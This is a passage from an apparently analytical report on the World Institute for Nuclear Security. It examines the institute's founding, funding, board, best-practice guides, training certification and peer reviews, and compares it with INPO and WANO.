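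The guards may not work for the operator. Kaser and Howsley (2020) point out in *Advancing Good Practice*, a paper for an IAEA conference, that in many countries they belong to the police or gendarmerie. The guard force is then in effect part of the state, and its accountability to the company is unclear. A peer review that found fault with it would go to a manager who had no power to fix the problem. WANO's reviews depend on the recipient being able to act on them, so this seems to me a more serious obstacle than secrecy.

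Much of a plant's security doesn't depend on the threat, though. Reviewers could check whether the alarms work, whether staff report odd behaviour, and whether anyone cancels the pass of an employee who leaves. Byttebier similarly suggested that government agencies define the threat and plants concentrate on their own weaknesses.

Attacks are also too rare for anyone to calculate a meaningful failure rate. Nuclear Engineering International counted nine armed attacks on or bombings of nuclear installations worldwide in the 50 years to 2019, most of them against reactors still under construction. A badly protected plant could run for its whole working life without anyone trying to break in, and its record would look the same as a well-protected plant's.

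But reactor meltdowns are rare too, so INPO counts smaller, more frequent problems, such as automatic shutdowns. Security also has smaller failures, like the broken detectors in Japan, and the NRC once used performance indicators for parts of physical protection in place of some direct inspection. Such counts show whether a plant maintains its equipment. They are less useful for predicting whether it would defeat an attack, because an intelligent attacker looks for weaknesses that the counts don't cover.

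Insurance is the least certain obstacle. INPO's safety evaluations affect what American utilities pay for insurance, but it is unclear whether any insurer gives a discount for good security. There is no peer grade for security, so insurers lack the kind of evidence that INPO gives them on safety. This lack of evidence looks more like a result of leaving security out than a reason for it, since insurers could start using a grade once one existed.

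### Howsley's reply

Roger Howsley, then WINS's executive director, argued for years that the industry overstated these obstacles. He accepted that safety and security differ in important ways, but about ten years after WINS opened he told Nuclear Engineering International that the differences did not justify managing security in isolation. He blamed that isolation for almost all of the potential weaknesses in nuclear security.

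His answer to the secrecy problem was that companies can discuss how they manage security without describing how they protect a particular site. Kaser and Howsley complained that people too often refuse to talk about security at all in case they reveal something to a critic or an attacker. They wanted companies to report regularly on their security performance and leave out the sensitive parts. Without seeing a site's security plans, a reviewer could ask who on the board is responsible for security, what the board hears about it and how often, and whether the security manager has any say over the budget. The answers might be revealing. Howsley told a meeting reported by the European Nuclear Society that most nuclear companies' boards had committees on finance, environment and safety, but very few had one on security.

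WANO's reviews of head offices are already a suitable place for such questions. Every member had had at least one by 2018, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Howsley wanted security to be reviewed in the same way, and in 2019 he suggested that WANO could start with cyber risks and insider threats.

He also made a sharper charge against WANO, asking "How can anyone ever conclude that nuclear operations are safe" without also assessing security. His logic is hard to fault, because a saboteur who disables a cooling system can cause the same release of radiation as a broken pump. A plant with excellent operators and ineffective security is therefore not safe for the people who live near it. WANO could reply that its grade covers only the operation of the plant and that it never claimed to cover more. That is fair as long as everyone who relies on the grade understands this limit.

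WANO's better defence is that its safety reviews work because people talk freely to visitors from other countries. If the visitors also asked about guards and alarms, governments might want to vet them or keep some nationalities out. WANO could then damage a working system of safety reviews to gain a limited one for security. Keeping to questions about management would reduce this risk, but probably not remove it.

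### Would a theft hurt every operator?

INPO's members accept one another's criticism largely because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Howsley and WINS believe the same applies to security. WINS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) argues that without credible security there can be no lasting public trust or long-term investment in nuclear energy. Kaser and Howsley add that an attack could cause far more anxiety than its effect on health would warrant.

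This is surely right for an act of sabotage that released radiation. The public probably wouldn't care much whether a terrorist or a tsunami had caused it, and politicians in other countries would ask whether their own plants were next.

Lesser incidents have harmed the industry as a whole much less. The sabotage at Doel led Belgium to tighten its rules, but it affected the industry elsewhere far less than Fukushima did. After the failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the regulator barred the plant from operating for two years, and TEPCO bore the direct penalty. An operator could reasonably conclude from these cases that security lapses at other companies are mostly those companies' problem.

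Theft is different again, because many power companies hold no material usable in a bomb. If a thief took some from a government laboratory, the public might blame the government. A bomb made from it would be a catastrophe wherever it went off, and could well turn people against everything nuclear, but a utility can do very little about security at a laboratory it doesn't run.

Attackers also choose their targets, so better security at one plant may send them to a weaker one, whereas better safety at one plant helps all the others a little. Each operator therefore has some reason to want better protection than its neighbours, and less reason to help them catch up, unless it believes that an attack anywhere would ruin them all.

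The best evidence that nuclear plants share the consequences of an attack comes from aviation. The hijackers of September 2001 struck no nuclear site, but nuclear plants still had to pay for new security. Byttebier's list of what they added includes double fences, more patrols, biometric checks and longer staff screening. Nuclear Engineering International also observed that many improvements in nuclear security since then had followed from failures in aviation. A serious attack on one nuclear plant would presumably bring new costs to all the others, however well protected they were.

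Operators may accept this in principle and still not act on it, since it took one accident to create INPO and another to create WANO. Howsley expected that bringing safety and security together would likewise take "years or a major incident".

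## Why was WINS founded, and who runs and pays for it?

INPO and WANO each began after a reactor accident. The founders of WINS wanted nuclear security to have a similar body before anyone stole material for a bomb or sabotaged a reactor. The idea came from Charles Curtis, then president of NTI, who proposed it at the 2005 conference of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), a professional society for people who guard and account for nuclear material.

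Curtis (2009), in *NTI President Charles B. Curtis speaks at the 50th Annual meeting*, recalled the argument four years later. Governments had started several programmes to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, but nobody had a plan for identifying the best security practices or spreading them to every site that needed them. Curtis thought regulators could not do this efficiently, but people in the field could do it voluntarily. He reminded the audience that in 1970 their society had bluntly criticised how the US Atomic Energy Commission protected nuclear material in transit, and asked them to show similar leadership.

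The society formed a committee straight away, and people from NTI and the US Department of Energy joined in the planning. They also tested whether experts from different countries could talk about security at all. In June 2005 NTI sponsored two week-long workshops in Prague, one on accounting for nuclear material and one on physical protection. INMM's *Global Best Practices for Nuclear Materials Management* reports that several dozen experts attended each and largely agreed on good practice. The society stressed that the results were "neither standards nor requirements". Curtis said that the workshops and a pilot programme in Norway had shown that people could share good practice without giving away secrets. He was not a neutral judge, but the meetings did take place, which answers the objection that secrecy would rule out any discussion.

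### Not waiting for a disaster

Roger Howsley, who helped to plan WINS after 27 years at British Nuclear Fuels, explained the timing in World Nuclear News' *WINS for security cooperation*. He said security professionals had a "strong common interest not to wait until a security event" before they cooperated. They guarded the same kinds of material in the same types of building, and all had to keep unauthorised people out.

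Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chaired NTI, warned of a "security Chernobyl". In the Council of American Ambassadors' *The World Institute for Nuclear Security*, he argued that terrorists would go where material was most vulnerable, which was not necessarily where there was most of it. So a country with excellent security would still be at risk from a badly guarded laboratory abroad.

World Nuclear News traced the WINS initiative to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But those attacks hit no nuclear site and, judging by who offered money, they worried governments and charities more than they worried power companies.

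The founders were surely right that it would be better to act before an attack. But Three Mile Island had frightened American utilities into paying for inspectors and listening to criticism, as well as showing them that cooperation was useful. A security body founded without such a fright would have to get its money and authority from somewhere else.

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher on nuclear terrorism, wanted something stronger than a place to exchange ideas. In NTI's *Securing the Bomb 2007*, he called on the nuclear industry to launch its own WANO for security, which would use peer reviews and other methods to bring the worst performers up to the level of the best. He noted that NTI was already leading an effort to set up such a body, so he was supporting Curtis's idea rather than proposing it first.

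WINS as launched differed from Bunn's version in two ways. A charity, a professional society and a government department organised it, whereas Bunn had wanted the industry to take the initiative. NTI's *WINS is Launched in Vienna* also described collecting and sharing best practices but did not mention peer review.

Bunn also gave strong reasons to doubt that a voluntary body would achieve much. Bunn's *Securing Nuclear Stockpiles Worldwide* lists the obstacles to better security, including secrecy, worries about national sovereignty, and resistance from the managers who would have to pay for it. Bunn wrote that most managers would invest in expensive measures only if the government required them. If so, a body like WINS could help a site make better use of the equipment and guards it already had, but it would rarely get a reluctant company to buy more. That is presumably why Bunn treated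 regulation as central and the industry body as a complement.

### The launch

WINS opened on 29 September 2008, the first day of the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna. NTI committed $3 million, with money from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, an American charity. The Energy Department matched the $3 million, and Norway gave $100,000 to help security staff from developing countries take part. Canada was another early funder.

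The IAEA reported that WINS was starting with $6 million in donations and planned to reach an annual budget of $8 million within two years. Arnaudo, in *New Global Nuclear Security Institute Formed*, gave the timeframe as two to five years. The founders hoped some of the money would come from industry. In his speech at the launch, Samuel Bodman, the US energy secretary, encouraged the private sector and other countries to contribute (Bodman (2008), in *World Institute for Nuclear Security Launch*). But none of the donors announced that day was a nuclear company.

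WINS planned to start with highly enriched uranium and plutonium and eventually cover all radioactive material. Starting there made sense if the aim was to prevent nuclear terrorism. Bunn judged in 2007 that the risk of theft was highest in Russia, in Pakistan and at research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. There were more than 140 such reactors, and some had little more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence.

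But the choice may also have made it harder to win over the power companies, since many of them held no such material. Nunn answered that a terrorist nuclear attack would "cast a dark cloud over the entire nuclear community", wherever the material had come from. He may well have been right, but such an attack was a less immediate threat to a utility than another meltdown.

### Is WINS led by operators?

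WINS is not an industry body like INPO, though its founders' focus on operators can make it look like one. Two months before the launch, Will Tobey, then a senior official at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, endorsed the project and said it would focus on the operators who have "first line responsibility" for security (Tobey (2008), in *Plenary Address to the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management 2008 Conference*). Howsley, the first executive director of WINS, had been in charge of security at a large operator.

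Its board gives a different impression. WINS listed five members in its 2025 annual report:

- John Barrett, the chair, is a retired Canadian ambassador who later headed the Canadian Nuclear Association, a trade body.
- Mary Alice Hayward, the vice-chair, is a former deputy director general of the IAEA.
- Piet de Klerk is a retired Dutch diplomat who was a lead negotiator for the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit.
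- Chris Chater is chief technical officer of URENCO, which enriches uranium.
- Kathleen Heppell-Masys is a vice-president of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company.

Only Chater and Heppell-Masys hold jobs in the nuclear industry, and neither works for a power utility. INPO's board, by contrast, consists almost entirely of utility chief executives.

The first two chairs came from the organisations that provided the starting money. Curtis was the founding chair, and Tobey held the post until December 2024. Nunn (2018), in *Remarks by Former Senator Sam Nunn*, said that WINS would not have happened without Tobey and Bodman. Appointing early backers is common in new organisations, but it shows that the push to create WINS came more from Washington than from the companies that ran the sites.

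Ordinary members don't seem to control WINS either. People join as individuals, and the more than 10,000 who have joined include regulators, police officers, academics and students. Membership is free, and WINS says it charges nothing for its events. Curtis told the 2009 conference that joining would cost nothing "for the next year and a half", so the founders may have intended to charge for membership eventually.

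In its statement for 2025, the board mentions a "General Assembly of WINS Voting Members" but doesn't explain who these members are. They probably don't include everyone who has signed up for the newsletter and the library. WINS is an international non-governmental organisation under Austrian legislation from 2021. It also has a status equivalent to an American charity's, so American organisations can deduct their donations from tax.

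Operators take part in WINS, and some help write its guides, but a small board of mostly former officials directs it. The funders that its annual reports name for particular projects are mainly governments.

### Who pays

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | €4.05m | €3.91m |
| Income from delivered programmes | €3.58m | €3.54m |
| Corporate donations and other income | €0.47m | €0.37m |
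| Expenses | €3.65m | €3.78m |
| Money reserved for particular programmes, at year end | €4.13m | €2.75m |

The first column comes from WINS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which WINS published before the auditors had finished, and the second comes from the next year's report. The table of income and expenses in the newer report is still labelled 2024, probably by mistake, because its figures differ from those in the earlier report and it appears next to a balance sheet for the end of 2025.

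At 2025 exchange rates, WINS's income was about $4.4 million, a little over half the annual budget its founders hoped for, even before allowing for inflation. INPO spends about 25 times as much on one country's plants. WINS listed 17 staff in its latest report, and INPO has about 300.

About 90 percent of WINS's 2025 income was for programmes it had delivered. The accounts don't break this down by donor, but the annual reports name several governments. Norway is paying for a project in West Africa, Canada for training in South Africa and Southeast Asia, and Sweden's nuclear regulator for scholarships for young Ukrainians. Some of the programme income may also have come from companies, since WINS sells courses and reviews. The other tenth includes corporate donations, but WINS doesn't separate them from "other income", so it is hard to tell exactly how much the industry contributes.

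The United States has probably remained a donor. The board's statement for 2025 cites an audit of whether WINS had followed the American rules for federal grants, which it would have little reason to commission if it had no such grants. It is less clear whether American budget cuts since 2025 have affected WINS. The money it holds for future programmes fell by a third during 2025. At its recent rate of work, it had enough for about fourteen months at the start of the year and about nine at the end. Donors may have been giving less, or WINS may have carried out projects they had paid for in advance. Programme income hardly changed, so any cuts had not yet had much effect on its work.

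WINS would have little protection if a large donor left. Its operating reserve is €150,000, or about two weeks' spending. It has about €250,000 more that donors have not tied to a particular programme.

### What donors get to decide

A government that pays for a specified project has a large influence on what WINS does, even if it never interferes in how WINS does it. Canada's foreign ministry and Norway's development agency both fund projects at WINS, and such bodies naturally want to help other countries. The Norwegian agency supports the work in West Africa, where WINS staff met officials and others in 2025 in Nigeria, Ghana, Togo and Senegal, none of which has a nuclear power plant. The project may be very worthwhile, because hospitals and factories there use radioactive sources that need protection. But these sources are very different from the bomb material that WINS was supposed to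 tackle first, and the project has little to offer a security manager at a French or American reactor.

Members have some influence over these choices, though the donor still decides whether to pay. WINS surveys its members every year and uses the answers in its funding proposals to show which problems many of them share.

WINS describes itself as nonpartisan and completely independent of the IAEA, and there is no sign that donors dictate the content of its guides. The donors are more likely to affect who trusts WINS. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden all belong to NATO. With Norwegian support, WINS also published interviews with Ukrainians about Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and launched them at the Swedish embassy in Washington. There were good reasons to record what happened at the plant, but Russia has one of the world's two largest stocks of bomb material,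 and its operators are now unlikely to regard WINS as neutral.

Donor funding also has advantages. It lets WINS admit people from poor countries for free, and no operator can silence it by refusing to pay dues. But it gives operators little stake in WINS, since those that pay nothing waste no money by ignoring it. A utility that pays for INPO has a reason to ask what it is getting for its money and to complain if other members ignore the advice.

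### The new corporate membership

WINS is now trying to involve companies more closely. In its 2025 report, it added a corporate membership programme to its four existing areas of work. WINS had taken corporate members before: the owner and the operator of the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates became lifetime members in 2017, according to WINS's *The Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) and Nawah Energy Company*. The new programme is broader. In *Our Members*, WINS invites operators, equipment suppliers, law firms and insurers to apply, and promises them cheaper certification for their staff, invitations to private forums, a part in writing guides, and the use of a members' logo.

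WINS doesn't publish its corporate membership fee, but the scheme could presumably bring in money that isn't tied to a donor's project, the kind WINS has least of. It could also give companies more say in what WINS works on, though the published benefits don't include a vote. WINS checks only that an applicant fits its "mission and values", so a corporate member can tell its regulator and customers that it is committed to nuclear security without having had its security inspected. INPO, by contrast, requires its members to open their plants to inspectors.

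## What does WINS do for its members?

WINS mainly does two of the five things an industry body can do. It shares information through guides and workshops, and it certifies people through the WINS Academy. It also sells inspections to sites that ask for them, though it reports very few. It lobbies governments mostly to support its training, and it has no power to punish a site for poor security.

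### Who the members are

At the end of 2025, WINS had 10,406 individual members in 169 countries, and nearly all the activity it reports is for them. INPO's members, by contrast, are companies. When a security manager joins WINS, the employer promises nothing and may not know about it.

WINS groups its members by type of employer, and no group, including "industry and end-users", makes up more than 17 percent of the total. The industry group presumably includes hospitals with radioactive sources as well as power companies. Of the 1,284 people who joined in 2025, 184 were from Nigeria, 173 from the United Kingdom and 77 from the United States.

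Membership grew by 1,193 during the year, so only about 90 people can have dropped out. This is probably weak evidence that members value WINS, because membership is free and they have little reason to resign. Some of the 10,406 members may not have opened a newsletter in years.

Attendance at events is a better guide to who takes part. WINS held 17 events in 2025 with 713 participants, of whom 29 percent came from industry and end users. In 2024 the share was about a fifth, and WINS's previous report gives total attendance that year as 1,447. The number of people from industry therefore fell, from at least 270 to a little over 200, and industry's share rose only because attendance by everyone else fell faster.

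### How WINS writes a guide

WINS's main publications are its International Best Practice Guides, on subjects such as insider threats, cybersecurity, transport and security exercises. Each guide contains advice, a self-assessment questionnaire, and a maturity scale on which an organisation rates how developed its security management is.

WINS usually develops its guides from conversations among people who do the work. For the third edition of *Nuclear Security Culture*, published in 2016, it drew on a workshop that Harvard University had organised the previous August. Matthew Bunn, who had earlier called for a security body with peer reviews, made suggestions and reviewed the text. WINS also used the experience of security staff, site managers and regulators, and kept to the IAEA's terminology where it could. It asked readers to send corrections.

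WINS writes some guides with trade associations, which know their own industries better than it does. It wrote *Nuclear Transport Security* (2014) with the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), and the US Energy Department helped to pay for it. Another partner is the International Irradiation Association, whose members use powerful gamma sources for jobs such as sterilising medical equipment. WINS and the association's joint guide, *Security of Radioactive Sources Used in Industrial Radiation Processing* (2025), disclaims all liability and tells readers to take professional legal advice.

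In 2024 WINS revised the whole series so that the advice, the questions and the scale in each guide matched more closely. In 2025 it updated the guide on insider threats and added one on moving radioactive sources securely.

The guides are voluntary, but a regulator can draw attention to them. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the one on security culture as additional guidance alongside the IAEA's documents. This gives a British security manager a reason to read it, but operators may still achieve the regulator's outcomes in other ways.

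WINS's latest report lists 1,898 downloads, fewer than one for every five members, and 1,600 printed copies. A whole department can share one copy, so the number of readers may be higher. The heading gives the year as 2024, but the figures are probably for 2025, because the previous report has different ones.

### Placing an operator on the scale

The guide to security culture shows how the three parts work together. Security culture means the beliefs and habits that everyone from the board down brings to security. If staff don't believe anyone would attack their site, they will see the rules as a nuisance and look for ways round them. Much of the advice is therefore practical. For example, WINS suggests fitting doors that lock themselves, because people forget to lock doors, and letting staff identify rules that seem pointless.

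Other advice is for the board. WINS wants it to adopt a written security policy that settles who is accountable, how much risk the company will accept and what the board needs to know. A director could easily turn this into questions for a meeting:

- Which security decisions must managers bring to us, and how quickly?
- Which executive answers for security, and what qualifies that person to do so?
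- When did anyone last test our defences against an insider?

The hardest question for the security director may be how the company measures its security performance. Many companies count past failures, such as the number of times the regulator found a breach. WINS calls these lagging indicators and says they reveal little when incidents are rare. It recommends adding leading indicators, such as the results of drills and staff surveys, which could reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it. It adds that in health and safety, mature organisations often use about 70% leading indicators and 30% lagging ones.

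The 2016 edition includes a staff survey of 20 statements. Some are favourable, such as "Senior management think that security is important," and others are unfavourable, such as "It would be easy to steal things from this site undetected." Another is about whether managers sometimes expect people to take shortcuts. WINS advises companies to repeat the survey every year and not to let the security department run it, since the department would be assessing its own work.

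WINS chose the survey's statements by adapting INPO's list of the traits of a healthy safety culture to security. For instance, INPO wants workers to have a "questioning attitude", so one of WINS's statements is that attitudes to security on the site are complacent. In this respect WINS did follow its founders' model, but companies use the survey to examine themselves, whereas INPO sends in a team.

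At a hypothetical utility with one nuclear plant, the security department runs the whole security programme, briefs staff on the rules once a year and sends senior managers a short general report. The department measures its performance by how often the regulator catches it breaking a rule. Senior managers regard security as an unavoidable cost and think an attack extremely unlikely. Staff follow the rules but find them intrusive.

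This utility is at level 4, "developing", on WINS's scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). At level 5, "ineffective", staff would ignore the rules and managers would do the legal minimum as cheaply as possible.

To reach level 3, "good", the utility would put a committee of senior managers in charge of security, let staff respond at briefings and start using some leading indicators. At level 2, "highly effective", its front-line staff would act on weaknesses they noticed, and it would put a lot of work into prevention, including testing its own arrangements. To reach level 1, "world class", it would need a security policy overseen by the board, staff who give security the same priority as safety, and no complacency anywhere in the organisation.

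Most real companies would be harder to place. The utility's board might adopt an excellent written policy, as at level 1, while the security department still counts only the regulator's findings, as at level 4. The 2016 scale has no rule for combining the two, so managers could pick the more flattering level. It is also difficult for a company to check whether it is at the top level, because complacent companies are the least likely to notice their complacency.

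The exercise can still be useful. If the security director puts the company at level 4 and the chief executive puts it at level 2, they have discovered an important disagreement, whichever of them is right. But the scale doesn't measure whether the guards would stop an attack. WINS recommends testing that separately with force-on-force exercises, because many systems that work well on paper do badly against an intelligent opponent.

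The current edition of *Nuclear Security Culture* still has a questionnaire and a five-level scale, and so does WINS's 2025 guide, *Managing Insider Threats in the Nuclear Industry*. That guide covers the types of insider, what they might target, and how to design and evaluate a programme against them. WINS presents the scale as an aid for "benchmarking", which normally means comparing yourself with others. But a company that fills in the questionnaire on its own can only compare itself with a description of good practice or with its own earlier answers, whereas INPO can tell a chief executive that other plants are doing better.

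### Talking without giving secrets away

WINS's workshops bring together people who would otherwise rarely meet. In April 2025, for example, 45 participants from 13 countries and five international organisations came to Vienna to discuss the nuclear supply chain, including counterfeit parts, cyberattacks through suppliers, and how to write security requirements into a contract. Buyers from different countries can discuss these problems without revealing where their companies station guards.

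Participants can also protect secrets by discussing an imaginary incident. In a tabletop exercise, they receive news of a made-up event in stages and decide what they would do. WINS held one in Bogotá in 2024 about moving a very small reactor securely, and a similar discussion in Vienna in 2025 about protecting radioactive sources during a war. Participants in the second came from Ukraine, Iraq, Libya, Colombia and 11 other places. Someone who has been through such an emergency can explain what went wrong in the fictional case without revealing how closely it resembles the real one.

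Some workshops also let people practise assessing another organisation's security. Twenty-nine participants from six Latin American countries visited Mexico's national nuclear research institute in November 2025 and acted as outside evaluators assessing cybersecurity. The exercise was useful training for peer review, though it was not a formal review of the institute.

When a conversation does become sensitive, members have to follow a code of conduct, which WINS publishes. Its main rules work like a simple confidentiality agreement:

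- A member who shares sensitive information should specify what needs protecting, for how long, who may see it and how they must handle it.
- The others may not pass it on without that member's consent, and should use it only for the purpose for which they received it.
- Members should not use one another's contact details for marketing.

WINS can exclude anyone who breaks the code. Exclusion is a mild penalty because membership is free, although the loss of reputation might be worse in a small profession. The code can't override national secrecy laws, so a British manager who may not legally describe an alarm system to a foreigner still can't do so at a WINS workshop. The code is useful for the large amount of information that isn't secret by law but that a company wouldn't want published.

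WINS says that it never acquires, stores or shares sensitive information about its members. This makes people more willing to take part, and leaves less for a spy or hacker to steal. It also means that WINS can't collect reports of failures and warn other sites, as INPO does. WINS had no authority to run a process for learning from security incidents, but its 2016 guide recommended that governments set one up, "perhaps similar to that used by INPO", with a regularly updated database.

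The Cyber Nuclear Forum probably comes closest to the exchange among operators that the founders wanted. NTI hosted it from 2019 until 2024, when WINS took over. Its members are cybersecurity specialists from nuclear facilities and related organisations, and more than 30 experts attended the autumn 2025 meeting in Amsterdam. Topics included lessons from letting contractors connect remotely to a plant's systems for maintenance. A small group that meets repeatedly is more likely to build trust than a webinar, and webinars accounted for 419 of the 713 participants at WINS's events that year.

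### The WINS Academy

Certification puts somewhat more pressure on people than a guide or workshop does, because candidates can fail. WINS launched its Academy at the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, with backing from six governments and several companies and foundations. The Academy offers a foundation module and eight specialisations: transport, cybersecurity, radioactive sources, governance, regulation, incident management, programme management, and security for scientists, technicians and engineers.

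WINS estimates that a module takes about 40 hours. Candidates study on their own, online or from a textbook, and normally have six months to finish. They then sit an exam that Pearson VUE, a testing company, supervises at a test centre or over a webcam. The exam for *Cybersecurity in the Nuclear Industry* gives candidates 45 minutes to answer 45 multiple-choice questions, and the pass mark is 65 percent. People who aren't native English speakers get another 15 minutes.

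Anyone who passes the foundation exam becomes a Certified Nuclear Security fundamentals Professional (CNSfP), and anyone who passes a specialised exam becomes a Certified Nuclear Security specialised Professional (CNSsP). Both certifications last five years, and holders can then renew them by taking another module, among other options. WINS used to require two exams for its main title and now requires one. It changed the rule to treat all learners consistently and give them more freedom over where to start. WINS says the modules and exams are as rigorous as before, but a candidate can now become a certified specialist without passing the foundation exam.

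The full package for WINS's *Nuclear Security Programme Management* costs €900. The exam alone costs €300, though WINS advises against buying it without studying the module.

In 2025 WINS gave out 343 scholarships and sold 96 full courses, so donors paid for nearly four out of five of these places. The scholarships help people in countries such as Ghana or Ukraine whose employers have no training budget. The low sales also suggest that few employers value the certificate enough to buy it, though some may send staff for the online course alone, which the 96 doesn't include.

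Candidates scheduled 546 exams in 2025, and WINS issued 326 certificates, 205 to men and 121 to women. We can't calculate a pass rate from these numbers, because some candidates miss their exam and others take it twice. By the end of the year the Academy's alumni network had 1,457 members, 229 more than a year before. That increase is smaller than the number of certificates issued, probably because some certificates went to people who already had one.

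WINS relies partly on volunteers to find new candidates. In 2025 it had 47 "ambassadors" in 27 countries, all alumni who promote the Academy at work and in their region with their employers' support.

### What does the certificate show?

A certificate shows that its holder knew enough on the day to pass a supervised test of one subject. A new security manager who has passed has at least encountered the main treaties, understands what a design basis threat is for, and has read about incidents elsewhere. An employer hiring from abroad also gets a qualification that means the same thing in Mexico and Malaysia.

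The certificate shows much less about whether the holder can do the job. A multiple-choice exam can't test whether someone would persuade a chief executive to replace a fence, or stay calm when an alarm goes off at night. It doesn't show experience either, because WINS requires no previous knowledge or other qualifications. By comparison, candidates for the American Nuclear Society's general certificate for nuclear professionals normally need two years of nuclear work, two years of nuclear education or 80 hours of relevant professional training before they can sit the exam, according to the society's *CNP exam applications now open*.

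WINS compares security management with established professions. As Nuclear Engineering International put it, nobody would go to an accountant without being confident that they were properly qualified and certified, so it is surprising that people in charge of nuclear security often have no equivalent qualification. The point about security is fair, but the Academy's training still falls far short of an accountant's. Accountants typically spend years qualifying, and in many countries the law reserves some of their work for qualified people, whereas a 40-hour course is closer to the first step in such a career.

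WINS's publications don't name any regulator or employer that requires its certificate. An employer could require it for its own staff, and a company can buy courses in bulk and distribute them. WINS set up the Academy because certificates were often compulsory for jobs in nuclear safety but not in security management.

The certificate therefore differs from the accreditation of American plants' training programmes, which the NRC relies on. A utility that lost its accreditation would have to answer to the regulator. A WINS certificate belongs to an individual, who keeps it when changing jobs, and no rule requires operators to employ certified staff.

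A regulator could change this fairly easily, for instance by requiring every site to have a certified security manager. Operators would then buy many more courses, and WINS would need fewer donors to pay for them. But the regulator would first have to decide whether a short exam tests a security manager well enough, and it would be giving a private body outside its control a say in who could hold the job.

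### What governments promised in INFCIRC/901

Governments have backed the WINS Academy in writing. At the 2014 summit, 35 states promised, among other things, to ensure that the people accountable for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent". Twelve states later followed this up with a statement specifically about the Academy, and Canada sent it to the IAEA in December 2016. The agency distributed the *Joint Statement on Certified Training for Nuclear Security Management* (2016) to its members as an information circular, INFCIRC/901. Distributing it at Canada's request doesn't amount to endorsing WINS.

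In the statement, the twelve countries said they intended to support the Academy's expansion through advocacy, help with peer review, contributions or "other means as necessary". They did not promise to make anyone take the exam, and the statement sets no targets or deadlines. According to WINS, Jordan, Romania and Malaysia have since joined them. Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan and Japan have not, so most of the world's largest nuclear programmes are outside the arrangement.

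The clearest case of WINS lobbying concerns security training. Its paper *Promoting Excellence and Demonstrated Competence for Nuclear Security Training* describes how it sought commitments from governments and industry to keep training going after the summits ended. WINS also recommended in the paper that national training centres use standards from a recognised certifying body, because schemes that centres invented for themselves would not last. That may well be true, as a small country would struggle to write and update its own exams. But WINS had an interest in this advice, since it had set up what it calls the world's first certified programme for nuclear security managers. Trade bodies usually lobby for what their members want, whereas WINS was mainly asking governments to support its own programme.

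### Peer reviews that only the host can see

WINS also offers peer reviews, the service that Bunn and later Howsley thought most important. A site or company requests a review and pays a commercial fee, and WINS sends experienced security specialists to look at a particular subject, such as cybersecurity or security culture. They judge how mature the organisation's arrangements are and recommend improvements. The review is confidential, and WINS promises that the results "belong solely to the host organisation".

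The best public description of the method comes from the irradiation industry. In 2021 WINS and the International Irradiation Association published a procedure for assessing plants that use gamma sources, after trying it out at a site in Europe. The assessors plan the review, prepare for it, carry it out, report what they found and follow it up. They cover seven areas:

- governance
- physical protection
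- response to incidents
- security culture
- cybersecurity
- protection of information
- checks on staff

WINS has a separate paper on reviewing whether the security systems at reactors and other nuclear sites are ready for use, but supplies it only on request.

Very few of these reviews seem to take place. WINS completed one in 2024, for a large nuclear operator that it didn't name. Its 2025 report describes the service but doesn't give the number of reviews. INPO, by comparison, evaluates every American plant about every two years. WINS observed in 2024 that the nuclear industry has very few ways for companies to review one another's security, and said its service was meant to help fill that gap.

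WINS can't make anyone accept a review, and a company that volunteers for one has to pay, admit outsiders and perhaps get its government's permission. In return it gets advice it might have obtained from a consultant. Companies that already take security seriously are probably the most willing to do this, so the weakest sites are the least likely to ask.

WINS has moved away from outside inspection in the irradiation industry. The original version of the International Irradiation Association's *Methodology for assessing the effectiveness of security arrangements at gamma irradiation facilities* was for third parties, but the updated version helps operators assess themselves. Many more sites can afford self-assessment, and they don't have to show outsiders anything. But they lose the main benefit of a peer review, which is that an outsider may notice what the staff no longer do.

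The host also controls the results, which WINS may not share. A lesson from one site can therefore reach others only if the host agrees or WINS turns it into very general advice. INPO also keeps its evaluations private, but it can press a plant to act on them. If a WINS review found that half the cameras on a site didn't work, and the host did nothing, WINS could not make it repair them. The WINS code of conduct allows it to exclude a member for leaking information or acting dishonestly towards WINS, but has no penalty for neglecting security.

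A host can show its review to a regulator, an insurer or its own board, any of which could then press it to fix any problems. But a host has less reason to share a review when the results are bad.

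## Has WINS made nuclear sites more secure?

WINS publishes many figures, but most describe WINS itself rather than security at nuclear sites. For 2025 it reported its certificates, eight new partnership agreements, growth in its LinkedIn following and a 100 percent satisfaction rate at its events. Its three operational goals are to be a forum for security professionals, to extend its influence and to develop as a professional institute. WINS could achieve all three without any site becoming harder to attack.

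Outsiders check some of this work. In January 2026 WINS passed audits against two international standards, one for quality management and one for training services. Its board also cites donors' positive reviews of how WINS used their money. These checks are evidence that WINS runs its courses properly and spends grants as agreed, but such auditors have no reason to test the alarms at a member's site.

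### What members say

WINS also surveys its members, and about 650 replied in 2025. WINS asked how far they agreed that engaging with it had strengthened their competence and professionalism in nuclear security. The average answer was 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Between 74 and 85 percent responded favourably to each of four other statements, including that WINS's publications contain good information and that its events had made them better at their security duties.

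About 6 percent of members replied, and they were unusually active. At least 31 percent of them had attended a WINS event that year, compared with at most 7 percent of all members, since the events had only 713 participants in total. Nobody knows what the other 9,700 or so members think. If they had all given a neutral 3, the average for the whole membership would be about 3.1.

The answers are also limited evidence about the people who gave them. Someone who enjoyed a free course may judge it generously. A manager who has just learned how much can go wrong at a nuclear site might instead feel less competent than before, even though the course worked. Greater competence and a certificate are also of limited use to a manager without a budget.

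Still, a few hundred practitioners evidently find WINS useful, and fewer would probably have said so if its guides were poor. The most popular subjects that members suggested for future work included cybersecurity, insider threats, transport and artificial intelligence.

WINS could learn more by asking members what their sites had changed because of something they learned, and then checking some of the answers. For example, someone could verify a member's claim that its site now cancels staff passes on the day people leave their jobs.

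### Signs that people use the guides

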